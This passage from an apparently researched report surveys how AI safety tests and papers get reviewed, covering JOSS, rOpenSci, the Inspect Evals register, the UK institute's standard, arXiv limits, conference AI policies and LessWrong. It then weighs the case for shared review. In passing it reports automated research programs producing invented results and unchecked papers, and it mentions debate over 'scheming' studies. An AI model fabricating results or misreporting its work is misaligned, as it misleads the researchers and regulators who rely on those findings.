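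The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software, but only if both the paper and the software pass review by volunteer editors and reviewers. They look for tests, documentation, numbered releases and a licence. They also want evidence that other researchers use the software or soon will, and an account of the main design choices. If the submission includes original results, reviewers must be able to reproduce them.

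JOSS used to ask for roughly three months of a developer's work. Smith explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that AI tools can now sometimes produce that much code in three days, or even three hours. Since January 2026 the journal has therefore paid more attention to a project's history. Software written in private isn't eligible until it has had at least six months of public development, with releases and public discussion of faults and changes. Projects that were public from the start have no fixed minimum, but reviewers may look harder at one that is only weeks old. Developers can forge the dates on saved changes much more easily than months of conversation with strangers.

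The main drawback of this rule for safety tools is that it delays review. If Anthropic had developed Petri in private until its release in October 2025, the tool would not have been eligible until about April 2026, a month before version 3.0 came out. JOSS also excludes short-lived code written for a single use, which probably rules out most of the code behind individual safety papers.

JOSS lets authors use AI for almost any part of a submission, but they must state which tools they used and where, and confirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. An incomplete or false statement can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution, which is a much more credible threat than any in Sakana's licence. Reviewers may use AI to check their grammar or understand the code, but the scores and recommendations must be their own.

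rOpenSci, a community that reviews packages for the statistical programming language R, made smaller changes. An editor looks at each package first, helped by automated checks, and volunteer reviewers then suggest improvements, often over a long exchange with the authors. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* adds a requirement for authors who used AI to describe how they used it and affirm that they reviewed the results. An author might write, for instance, that the team isn't good at C and had a language model write the C code, so reviewers would know to examine the tests for that part. The editor checks that the description is good enough and may also consider whether people did enough of the work to make a review worthwhile.

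rOpenSci did not copy JOSS's longer track record because its authors often want advice on software at an early stage. Its main worry is that volunteers could end up thinking harder about a package's design than the people who submitted it. Heavy use of AI may also cost authors time, since reviewers can decline such packages and editors may need longer to find someone willing.

Neither announcement contains figures on whether the new rules have improved the software. Smith admits that the change would exclude some authors already waiting in JOSS's queue. Those authors can still make their software citable by depositing it in an archive such as Zenodo, but archives don't review the software they store. Most AI safety tools are written in Python, so they would go to pyOpenSci, which has its own AI rules, rather than rOpenSci.

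### The Inspect Evals register

Reviewing a new entry in the Inspect Evals register takes much less human time. An author opens a pull request with a short file about the evaluation. Software then checks that the file is complete and links to a public GitHub repository and one exact commit, and that no other evaluation has the same name. A pull request can add at most ten entries. Nobody can override these checks, so the author has to fix whatever failed.

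Claude then reads the evaluation's code. According to Inspect Evals' guide to the register, Claude checks that the tasks exist where the author says they do, that the description is accurate, and that the code doesn't steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run a model's code outside a proper sandbox. Another check, called "runnability", confirms that each file imports Inspect and sets up a task with a dataset and a scorer. It doesn't run the test, which could still crash halfway through. Failing any of these checks blocks the entry, but a maintainer can waive the failure, and authors can appeal.

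The system skips Claude's review when a change looks minor, to save effort. Updates to an evaluation's reported scores count as minor, so an author can replace published results without any AI check, though a human reviewer still handles the pull request.

The pinned commit protects users if someone takes over an author's GitHub account, because changing a listed evaluation's code would require a new pull request, which would trigger another review. But the pin doesn't fix the versions of the evaluation's dependencies unless the author also supplies a lock file, so a poisoned package like LiteLLM's could still get in.

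Inspect Evals doesn't require authors to meet its standards for validity and scoring. It plans to show users which good practices each evaluation follows, and its maintainers are considering baseline standards that could exclude an evaluation. For now, the scorer in the last section's example, which counted any reply containing "I can't help" as a refusal, would probably be accepted, because its code runs, does no harm and could match its description.

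### The UK institute's standard

The UK institute asks for more when outsiders contribute tests to its private collection. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out the conditions for tests of what AI agents can do unaided. The document is undated but uses the institute's original name, the AI Safety Institute, so it probably predates the February 2025 name change.

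A member of the institute's staff reviews each submission and does not accept a test that misses a required item. The scoring must be fully automatic, and the author must supply separate tests of any custom scorer. The author must also run a strong model on the evaluation and check the logs by hand for broken tools and lost connections. Each category of task needs a log of a model or a person completing at least one task. The author must also add a marker string so that people can later check whether the test has ended up in a model's training data.

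Reading the logs would probably expose the "I can't help" scorer, since the author would see answers marked as refusals. The rule about completed tasks is weaker, because a single success shows only that one task works. A benchmark with as many broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro could easily meet it.

Other items are only recommended, such as pinning the versions of the software that a test needs, asking an expert how a human would do the task, and choosing tasks that models won't master within one to two years. Black and colleagues also discourage asking a model to rate outputs on a numerical scale, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. Petri's judges rate outputs this way, although Petri measures behaviour and is not the kind of test the standard was written for.

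UK AISI's staff do this review, and the institute also maintains every test it accepts. Tests elsewhere don't have to meet the standard. In 2026 the institute published more of its methods in its Engineering Playbook, but other developers don't have to follow those either.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

AI researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, a free site that doesn't require peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is original, of interest to the field and properly prepared, and they can refuse it. They don't check whether the results are right.

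Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. According to The Insider, the AI section had grown more than sixfold in two years. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two new papers a month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

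Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and using up moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers for days or weeks.

Rejected papers count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time too. But a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a team of five can post ten papers a month. The owners of FARS would need 83 people to upload all 166 of its papers in one month.

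*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the limit. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. Most of the growth may come from people who send only one or two papers, or prolific groups may be dividing the uploads among their members. One month is weak evidence, and the total doesn't show whether the authors Dietterich complained about submitted fewer papers. How long papers wait for a moderator would be a better measure of the limit's success.

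arXiv has also threatened authors who post AI output without checking it with a one-year suspension. According to CERN Courier (2026), moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on this scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

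Two of arXiv's other measures rely on people outside arXiv to check papers. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one; before that, an academic email address was enough. In late 2025 the computer science section also began to turn away review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless they had already passed peer review, a requirement The Decoder described as an "external quality gate". SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that this was partly to ease the pressure on moderators and partly to encourage people writing such papers to publish elsewhere.

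### Machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences are short of reviewers as well. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. The detection company Pangram judged 21% of the reviews to be entirely AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR (2026) separately ran two detectors and told the senior researchers in charge of each paper which reviews both had flagged. Those researchers then decided whether each flagged review was poor.

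ICML, another leading conference, rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken a rule on using AI. These reviewers had to review because they had submitted papers, and each had agreed to the rule in advance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. The rejections had nothing to do with the quality of the papers.

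The clearest evidence that a check improves what gets published concerns invented references, which human reviewers had been missing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found more than 100 papers with invented references among those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. A statistics blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), reports that an independent analysis found at least 53 such papers at NeurIPS 2025.

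ICLR then used software to look up every reference in several databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and the authors could appeal. ACL 2026, the main conference on language processing, ran a similar check on papers it had already accepted. ACL says it found over 100 papers with references that did not exist and rejected them all. Their authors now have to resubmit in the normal way. EACL, ACL's European counterpart, now has a company check the references in every submission for its 2027 conference.

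These checks work only against careless authors or poor software. The AI Scientist-v2 takes its references from a database, so its papers would pass even when their scores can't be reproduced.

Conferences have different rules on AI-written text. For ICLR 2027, every paper must have a section on how its authors used AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results, but only recommends disclosing that AI drafted part of the paper. Authors are responsible for everything in the paper, so a substantial falsehood introduced by AI may lead to rejection. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* permits AI help with writing, but the conference may reject papers that are entirely AI-generated and bar their authors.

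The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers was stricter. People had to write the papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing. The organisers used Pangram to divide each paper into short passages and calculate the share that looked AI-written. They tested it on ten samples of human text and found that it did not flag any of the permitted kinds of editing. They then rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, mostly for very high scores, but in some cases for lower scores when the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Another 123 papers faced rejection unless their authors submitted evidence, such as a version history of the draft (NeurIPS, 2026).

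The rule saves reviewers from reading text that its authors may never have checked. But a detector can't check whether results are true, so it lets through false claims written by people and can stop accurate papers written by AI. The rule covers only position papers. It doesn't cover the NeurIPS track for new evaluations and datasets, where many safety tests could appear. Pangram classified at least half of the text as AI-generated in 43.7% of a sample of that track's 2026 submissions, up from 5.6% the year before.

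ICLR has also begun to limit submissions. For 2027, each person may be an author of at most 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major AI venue may submit only one paper without a more experienced co-author. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members. ICLR admits that many of these submissions were excellent and that the rule could tempt established researchers to put their names on work they did not do. Authors must also do some of the reviewing, and anyone on three or more papers must review at least six.

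ICLR encourages authors to submit their code, but its 2027 guidelines don't require reviewers to look at it. Even a careful reviewer may therefore miss the most common faults of generated papers, such as contradictions between a paper and its own files like those that Zhang and colleagues found. However, ICLR publishes rejected papers with their reviews and the authors' names, so anyone who finds such a paper later can see why reviewers turned it down.

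### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Safety researchers also publish on LessWrong, a discussion site where people post research notes, essays and sometimes full studies without peer review. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical work on AI alignment. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules presumably apply to them too.

LessWrong's moderators announced a new policy on AI-written text in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must go in a marked block with the model's name at the top, even if a person revised it afterwards. The rule doesn't cover light AI editing or AI-assisted research that a person writes up. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a certain level on an AI detector. The moderators used to apply this mainly to new users but now apply a similar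 rule to established users, and they planned to lower the level. A new user's post will probably also be rejected if it consists mostly of marked blocks.

The moderators are trying to ensure that readers can still treat writing as the author's testimony. A reader who sees "I was surprised by this result" should be able to assume that somebody was surprised, and to ask the author why they believe a claim.

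Neel Nanda objected in the comments that he would have to label several of his widely read posts on interpretability, because he dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. They were reluctant to let authors decide whether they stand behind AI-edited text, because even experienced users often judged this badly.

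The policy takes little of readers' and moderators' time, but it covers only prose, not code, and the detector doesn't check whether an experiment took place. A researcher who writes up an AI's invented results in their own words would comply with it.

### Tools and results that skip every check

None of these review schemes requires anyone to try the filter in the false paper from the previous section, which claimed that the filter blocked 99% of jailbreaks. The paper's author could post it on arXiv as one of their two papers that month, and the moderators would not rerun the experiment. If its references were real, it would pass the conferences' software. A reviewer might reject it for weak evidence but would not have to open the code, where the crash might be obvious. LessWrong would probably reject the text or require a label.

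Software can avoid review even more easily. JOSS and rOpenSci review only the tools that developers submit, and anyone can put a safety test on GitHub or PyPI without showing that it works. The Inspect Evals register covers individual evaluations, not the frameworks they run on or red-teaming programs like Promptfoo. Within Inspect Evals, the maintainers fully reviewed the older tests, so the newest tests, which are likely to be the ones used on new models, have been checked the least.

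The AI Scientist has had more outside scrutiny than most research-generation software because *Nature* published the paper describing it. But the journal's review covered the paper, not what users generate with the program. FARS's safety papers received at most a volunteer review after the program finished them.

Many of the most important safety results are never submitted to a journal or conference. An AI company can publish a safety report on its own website, using tests from any repository, and decide whether outsiders check the results first. Government evaluations, such as CAISI's reports on Chinese models, don't have to pass these checks either, though NIST may review them internally.

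## Should small projects that claim to advance safety be reviewed?

A few people can write a safety test in their spare time and publish it, and a government can start using it before any outsider has checked it. People in the field disagree about whether that should change. Some think publishing the code and the results is enough. Others want authors to disclose more and run automated checks, but don't want anyone to have the power to stop a release. Still others think someone independent should review a safety tool before anyone relies on it.

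### Publication is enough

Defenders of open posting see it as a better kind of review. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post about academic publishing, wrote that posting in the style of the Alignment Forum "has all the virtues of peer review without the massive downsides". A researcher who had just moved from neuroscience complained that waiting for reviewers greatly slowed the exchange of ideas. *Idea open access AI safety journal*, another LessWrong post, lists reasons against a safety journal, including that preprints are good enough and that readers can usually judge quality for themselves.

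Delay does more harm in AI than in most fields. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

Mandatory review would burden small projects most. A large institute can assign staff to gather the evidence reviewers want, but a student with a free month has to choose between doing the research and documenting it. Most small projects also have hardly any users, so reviewing them all would take up experts' time while protecting very few people.

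Formal review also misses faults. ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, went through several rounds of checks with nine subject experts. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, then used AI models to look for faults and found 12, all of which the benchmark's makers confirmed.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that outsiders will look. The founders of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, write that research posted online often gets no deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". They have a journal to promote, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes the same problem in ordinary software. According to Mozilla's *Motivation*, reading other people's code takes so long that it often "just doesn't happen", even at large, well-funded companies.

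*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence about the quality of safety tests. An AI agent read the instructions, answers and scoring code of 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks, looking for problems serious enough to make a task unsolvable. It flagged 25.7% of all tasks, but 42.2% of those in the 22 benchmarks on safety and alignment, the highest share of the nine subjects. People checked 56 of the serious problems, taken from 12 well-known benchmarks, and fully agreed with 73%. If that rate also held for the safety tests, about three in ten of their tasks would be broken.

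Making all these tests public had not been enough to get them fixed. The finding is also awkward for supporters of peer review, because many of the 168 benchmarks came from papers that NeurIPS had accepted.

Outsiders examine software that many people use, such as curl, and prominent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro. A weekend project that nobody uses does not need this scrutiny. Tests with few users are a problem when one of those users is a government or an AI company, because important decisions may depend on the results but outsiders have little reason to check them.

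### Information without a gate

The Inspect Evals register blocks an evaluation only for basic faults. Its maintainers plan to show users how each evaluation scores on other checks. "Individual users can decide how much they care about these scores", they write in their guide.

Letting users decide how much review a tool needs has an advantage over setting a single approval standard for everybody. A student comparing two small models can tolerate a few broken tasks, but a company deciding whether to release a model can't. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) makes a similar point about ordinary code. A tool that stays on a developer's own machine may only need a check that it isn't malicious, whereas code that ships to customers needs a much stricter audit.

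Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, make a detailed case for disclosure in a framework they call Responsible Research with AI. They describe three ways in which AI can benefit individual researchers and still harm research as a whole, and they argue that each needs its own remedy:

- **Hidden quality.** If nobody can tell how much of a paper an AI produced, employers and funders can't judge what its author is able to do. The remedy is disclosure, and it has to be compulsory because the author bears the cost of admitting to AI use while everyone else benefits.
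- **Harm to shared knowledge.** Researchers who use AI drift towards topics with plenty of data, and their papers become material for later studies and later models. No single researcher sees this happening. Somebody therefore has to monitor the whole field and find ways to make people take the harm into account.
- **Loss of skills.** Students who let AI do their coding and writing may never learn to do either. The remedy is in training, for example by having students write out a program's logic before they ask for the code.

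The framework was designed for academic research, but it also helps show what disclosure can do for safety tools. If an author explains how they wrote and tested a scorer, users can judge it better, which reduces the problem of hidden quality. Disclosure does much less about shared harm, because when ten organisations rely on the same faulty test, the people harmed may never see the author's statement. It also gives reviewers more to read. Castellacci and colleagues treat the extra checking that AI creates as a separate workload problem, and mainly suggest that research organisations explain it to funders.

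Authors may not disclose much, either. Castellacci and colleagues cite research in which only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclosed the use of a language model, and in which people rated papers 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew one had been used. They hope that disclosure will come to be seen as a sign of careful work, as registering a clinical trial in advance did. If papers with detailed disclosure statements still got worse reviews after journals began to display the statements, Castellacci and colleagues would rebuild this part of their framework around audits.

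Automated checks depend less on authors' honesty. BenchGuard, a program by Tu and colleagues, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and settings, and asks it to find contradictions. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions asked for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the scoring script looked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

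The researchers also ran BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model exactly matched 13 of them, and five models together matched 20. The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, but somebody had to sort the 383 findings it produced, which included duplicates. Tu and colleagues needed less than an hour to go through the ones that matched no known fault, so the audit is far cheaper than an expert review even with the human work included.

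These programs can't yet handle every kind of safety test. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with subjective scoring, and Tu and colleagues left out open-ended conversations, which are what Petri produces. AI reviewers are also better at finding errors than at judging whether work is worthwhile. In a trial, the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review, for under $1 a paper. According to a summary by the Alignment Journal's founders, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, especially for finding technical errors. But they were weak at judging novelty and significance, and 49.4% of reviewers said the AI reviews missed things people would have caught.

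A safety test called "deception" might instead measure whether a model knows obscure facts, and a check for contradictions would not catch this. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* therefore requires each evaluation in its own collection to have a report on whether the name, data and scoring fit what the test is supposed to measure. The maintainers recommend that AI agents draft the report, and a human maintainer then reviews the code. This divides the work well, but it is the heavier process that the register was meant to avoid.

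A quality score helps only the people who see it. A tester who picks an evaluation from the register may notice that it scores badly, but readers of the resulting safety report, who may include regulators or customers, probably won't.

### Review before anyone relies on a tool

Supporters of compulsory review are mainly concerned about readers who can't check a safety figure themselves and may learn that it was wrong only after someone misuses the model. They argue that makers who call something a safety test are asking people to trust it, and should have to earn that trust first.

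Transformer's article makes a similar argument about the whole field. It argues that safety researchers gave up academia's slow procedures for speed, so their ideas don't get enough scrutiny and outsiders have less reason to believe them. The article quotes researchers who compared work on "scheming" (AI models secretly pursuing their own goals) with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They warned that a close-knit group of worried people may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. If they are right, review by friends in the same field is not enough.

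People can support reviewing small safety projects without thinking highly of peer review. The writer Adam Mastroianni called it a "failed experiment". In reply, Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* quotes Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh, who thinks it is "like democracy, bad, but better than anything else". Under Black and colleagues' standard, the UK institute already requires evidence of quality checks before staff accept a test into its private collection.

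It is much harder to say who would review everything else. The Alignment Journal has eight experienced senior editors, but its scope excludes most of these tools. The editors decline benchmark and dataset papers without review, as well as evaluations of models' abilities or tendencies that contain no theoretical advance. That is reasonable for a journal about the foundations of alignment, but it means the new journal won't check the field's tests. rOpenSci's volunteers don't want to spend their time validating software that is largely AI-generated. Many of the other qualified people work for AI companies, which have an interest in the results.

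Good reviews also cost money. The Alignment Journal's founders expect to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000, or about $3,000 a paper. They point out that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the review would add only a few per cent. Some of the best-qualified reviewers couldn't be paid, because most staff at government bodies such as UK AISI aren't allowed to accept the money.

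Generated research, by contrast, can cost much less to produce than to review. Reviewing all 166 FARS papers at $3,000 each would cost about $500,000, more than two and a half times what they cost to produce. For a paper that cost $20 to generate, the review would cost 150 times as much as the research.

Charging authors for review wouldn't work for small projects. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that charges authors £1,950 after acceptance and pays editors and reviewers $100 for each review. Grants or institutions usually cover the fee, but a volunteer with neither would have to pay it personally. The organisations that use a test have more money than volunteers do, and more to gain from knowing that it works.

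### What a shared review saves

Users already spend staff time on checks, as those who ran their own on Inspect Evals did. If eight organisations each spent ten hours checking the same test, they would spend 80 hours in total. One shared review might take 20 hours rather than ten, because the reviewers would have to be more thorough and write up their findings for strangers. It would still save 60 hours overall.

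Programmers have tried sharing reviews on a large scale. Mozilla's tool cargo vet lets projects written in the programming language Rust publish their audits of the packages they use and accept audits by people they trust. When Mozilla compared Firefox with two other large Rust projects, the three used 406, 310 and 357 outside packages, and 107 were common to all three. If all three used the same versions, auditing those 107 once instead of three times would avoid 214 audits.

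The saving shrinks if every organisation still has work to do after the shared review, such as reading the report and checking its own set-up. Without sharing, *n* organisations that each spend *c* hours on a private check spend *nc* hours in total. If the shared review takes *S* hours and leaves each organisation *r* hours of work, sharing saves time only when *S* + *nr* is less than *nc*, so *n* must be greater than *S* / (*c* − *r*). In the example, two organisations break even if there is no leftover work. With four hours of leftover work each, it takes at least four organisations to save time. With seven and a half hours each, all eight save nothing, because 20 + 8 × 7.5 is 80 hours, the same as eight private checks.

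A review is likely to leave a lot of work for others when organisations use the same test in different ways. *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, a set of notes from a Rust conference, mentions a package that reviewers had approved only for people who switched on a particular safety setting. The reviewers could write this condition in a comment, but cargo vet couldn't check it automatically. Evaluations have many more settings, so a review of a hacking test with a limit of 50 turns may be of little help to a tester who allows 500.

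Distrust also reduces the savings. As LWN's *Vetting the cargo* explains, a shared audit saves work only for those who trust the auditor's judgement. If three of the eight organisations insist on their own 10-hour check, the total is 20 + 30 = 50 hours, less than 80. If six insist, the total is 80 again. An AI company might well distrust a review by a competitor, and a government might distrust one by a company whose models it is testing.

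New versions also cancel out the time saved. If the test changes three times in a year and each new version needs a full review, the reviewers spend 80 hours, the same time as eight organisations that each check one version and keep using it. Mozilla's *cargo vet* reduces this work by letting people audit only the differences between two versions. If each change took five hours to check, the year's total would be 35 hours.

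Finally, the saving assumes that all eight organisations would have checked the test themselves. If only two would have, the shared review takes 20 hours and replaces 20, so it saves no time. It would still be worth doing, because the other six would otherwise have relied on a test they never examined.

Sharing one review also means that if it misses a fault, every organisation misses it. Suppose a ten-hour check misses a certain fault half the time, and the 20-hour shared review misses it a quarter of the time. On average, four of the eight organisations would miss the fault with private checks, and two would with the shared review. But if the eight checked independently and told one another what they found, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Real checkers tend to overlook the same things, so the true chance would be higher, though probably still well below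 a quarter. For the most important tests, two separate reviews, both published, would therefore be better than one.

At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, a 20-hour review costs $3,000, the same as the Alignment Journal's estimate for a paper. Eight organisations sharing the cost would pay $375 each. That is trivial for an AI company, but each organisation would prefer the others to pay, since it could read the published report for free. A government or a large charity is more likely to pay for the first reviews than a group of users who all have to agree.

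### What should trigger a review

With so few reviewers, the choice of what to review matters more than the exact procedure. Castellacci and colleagues suggest a rule for how much researchers should disclose about their use of AI, modelled on the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. They multiply the chance that an error goes unnoticed by the damage it would do if it spread. Language editing scores low on both, because authors can see a bad sentence and it does little harm. Errors in statistical analysis are hard to see without repeating the work and affect every later study that cites it, so it scores high on both.

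The same rule works for safety tools, but neither quantity is easy to measure directly. Four things that are easier to observe can stand in for them.

A review should start with the project's claim, which determines how people will use it. People may read through a project described as "some code we used to study refusals", but they may install one described as a filter that "blocks 99% of jailbreaks". Authors could avoid review by making weaker claims, but that would be a good outcome, since a label such as "untested" is useful to readers.

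The number of users is a weaker reason for review than it seems. An error does more damage when a tool has more users, but more people might also notice it. Users of free software are also hard to count, because automated systems account for many downloads.

The stakes of the decisions based on a test are a better guide to whether it needs review than the number of people who use it. A test needs review if an AI company uses it to decide whether to release a model, even if it has no other users, but it may not if its thousand users are all students doing exercises. The author of a free tool usually can't know what people will decide with it, so the requirement has to apply to the user. An organisation that bases a high-stakes decision on a test should have to show that someone independent has reviewed the version it used. The author could still publish whatever they liked, which answers most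 of the worry that required review would restrict publishing.

How much the software does on its own matters because a person who reads each result has a chance to stop a bad one. A program that runs experiments, interprets them and publishes the conclusions without human review removes that chance and can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone looks.

### Three projects

| Project | Claim | Users | Decisions that depend on it | Acts alone? |
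|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend prototype | A first attempt to measure flattery | A few readers | None | No |
| Widely used test | A refusal rate for comparing models | Governments, companies, students | Whether to release a model | Only runs when someone starts it |
| Program that posts its own papers | New findings about safeguards | Anyone who finds a paper | Unknown | Yes |

If a student writes the prototype in a weekend and puts it on GitHub, nobody needs to review it. The student should say that it is untested and could run an automated audit, which can be inexpensive. The cheapest of Tu and colleagues' five models went through all 50 biology tasks for 53 cents. If a company later wants to quote the flattery score in a safety report, the stakes are higher, and the company should arrange and pay for a review, with the student free to help but not obliged to.

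Shared review makes most sense for a widely used test. An AI audit could first give the reviewers a list of likely faults. People who didn't write the test would then read a sample of real model replies beside their scores, which would expose a scorer that counts "I can't help" as a refusal whatever comes after it. They would publish a report naming the exact version and the settings they tried. The test could stay available throughout, but a regulator or a government institute could refuse to accept a score from an unreviewed version as evidence about a model release.

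The review would need repeating when the test or the models changed. A scorer that works on today's models can fail on a new one that phrases its refusals differently, even if nobody has altered the code. Each organisation would still have to check its own set-up, so the review would save only some of the 60 hours.

A program that posts its own papers is the hardest case, and something close to it already exists. The Alignment Journal's founders mention *Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability that they describe as fully automated, with language models doing the research and writing the papers. Publishing such papers in a separate journal at least lets readers know where they came from, whereas readers would have no such warning if a program posted on ordinary sites under a person's name.

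Reviewing a paper-generating program once wouldn't be enough, because every paper makes a new claim, and reviewing every paper would cost too much. It would be more practical to examine the program thoroughly before it starts posting, in particular what it does when an experiment crashes, and then to check a random sample of its papers against their code and logs. If one paper in ten contained invented results, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If reviewers found invented results, the owner should have to stop the program and repair it.

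Checking a sample of a program's papers can show that the program is unreliable, but it can't identify the bad papers outside the sample. Each paper should therefore carry a notice that nobody has checked it, until a named person has done so and taken responsibility for it. The owner should also post no more papers than people can sample properly. Otherwise unchecked papers pile up and later researchers and programs build on them, a harm to shared knowledge that disclosure alone doesn't prevent. Anyone who wants to use one of the program's safeguards in a real product should test it first, however well the program did in the sample.
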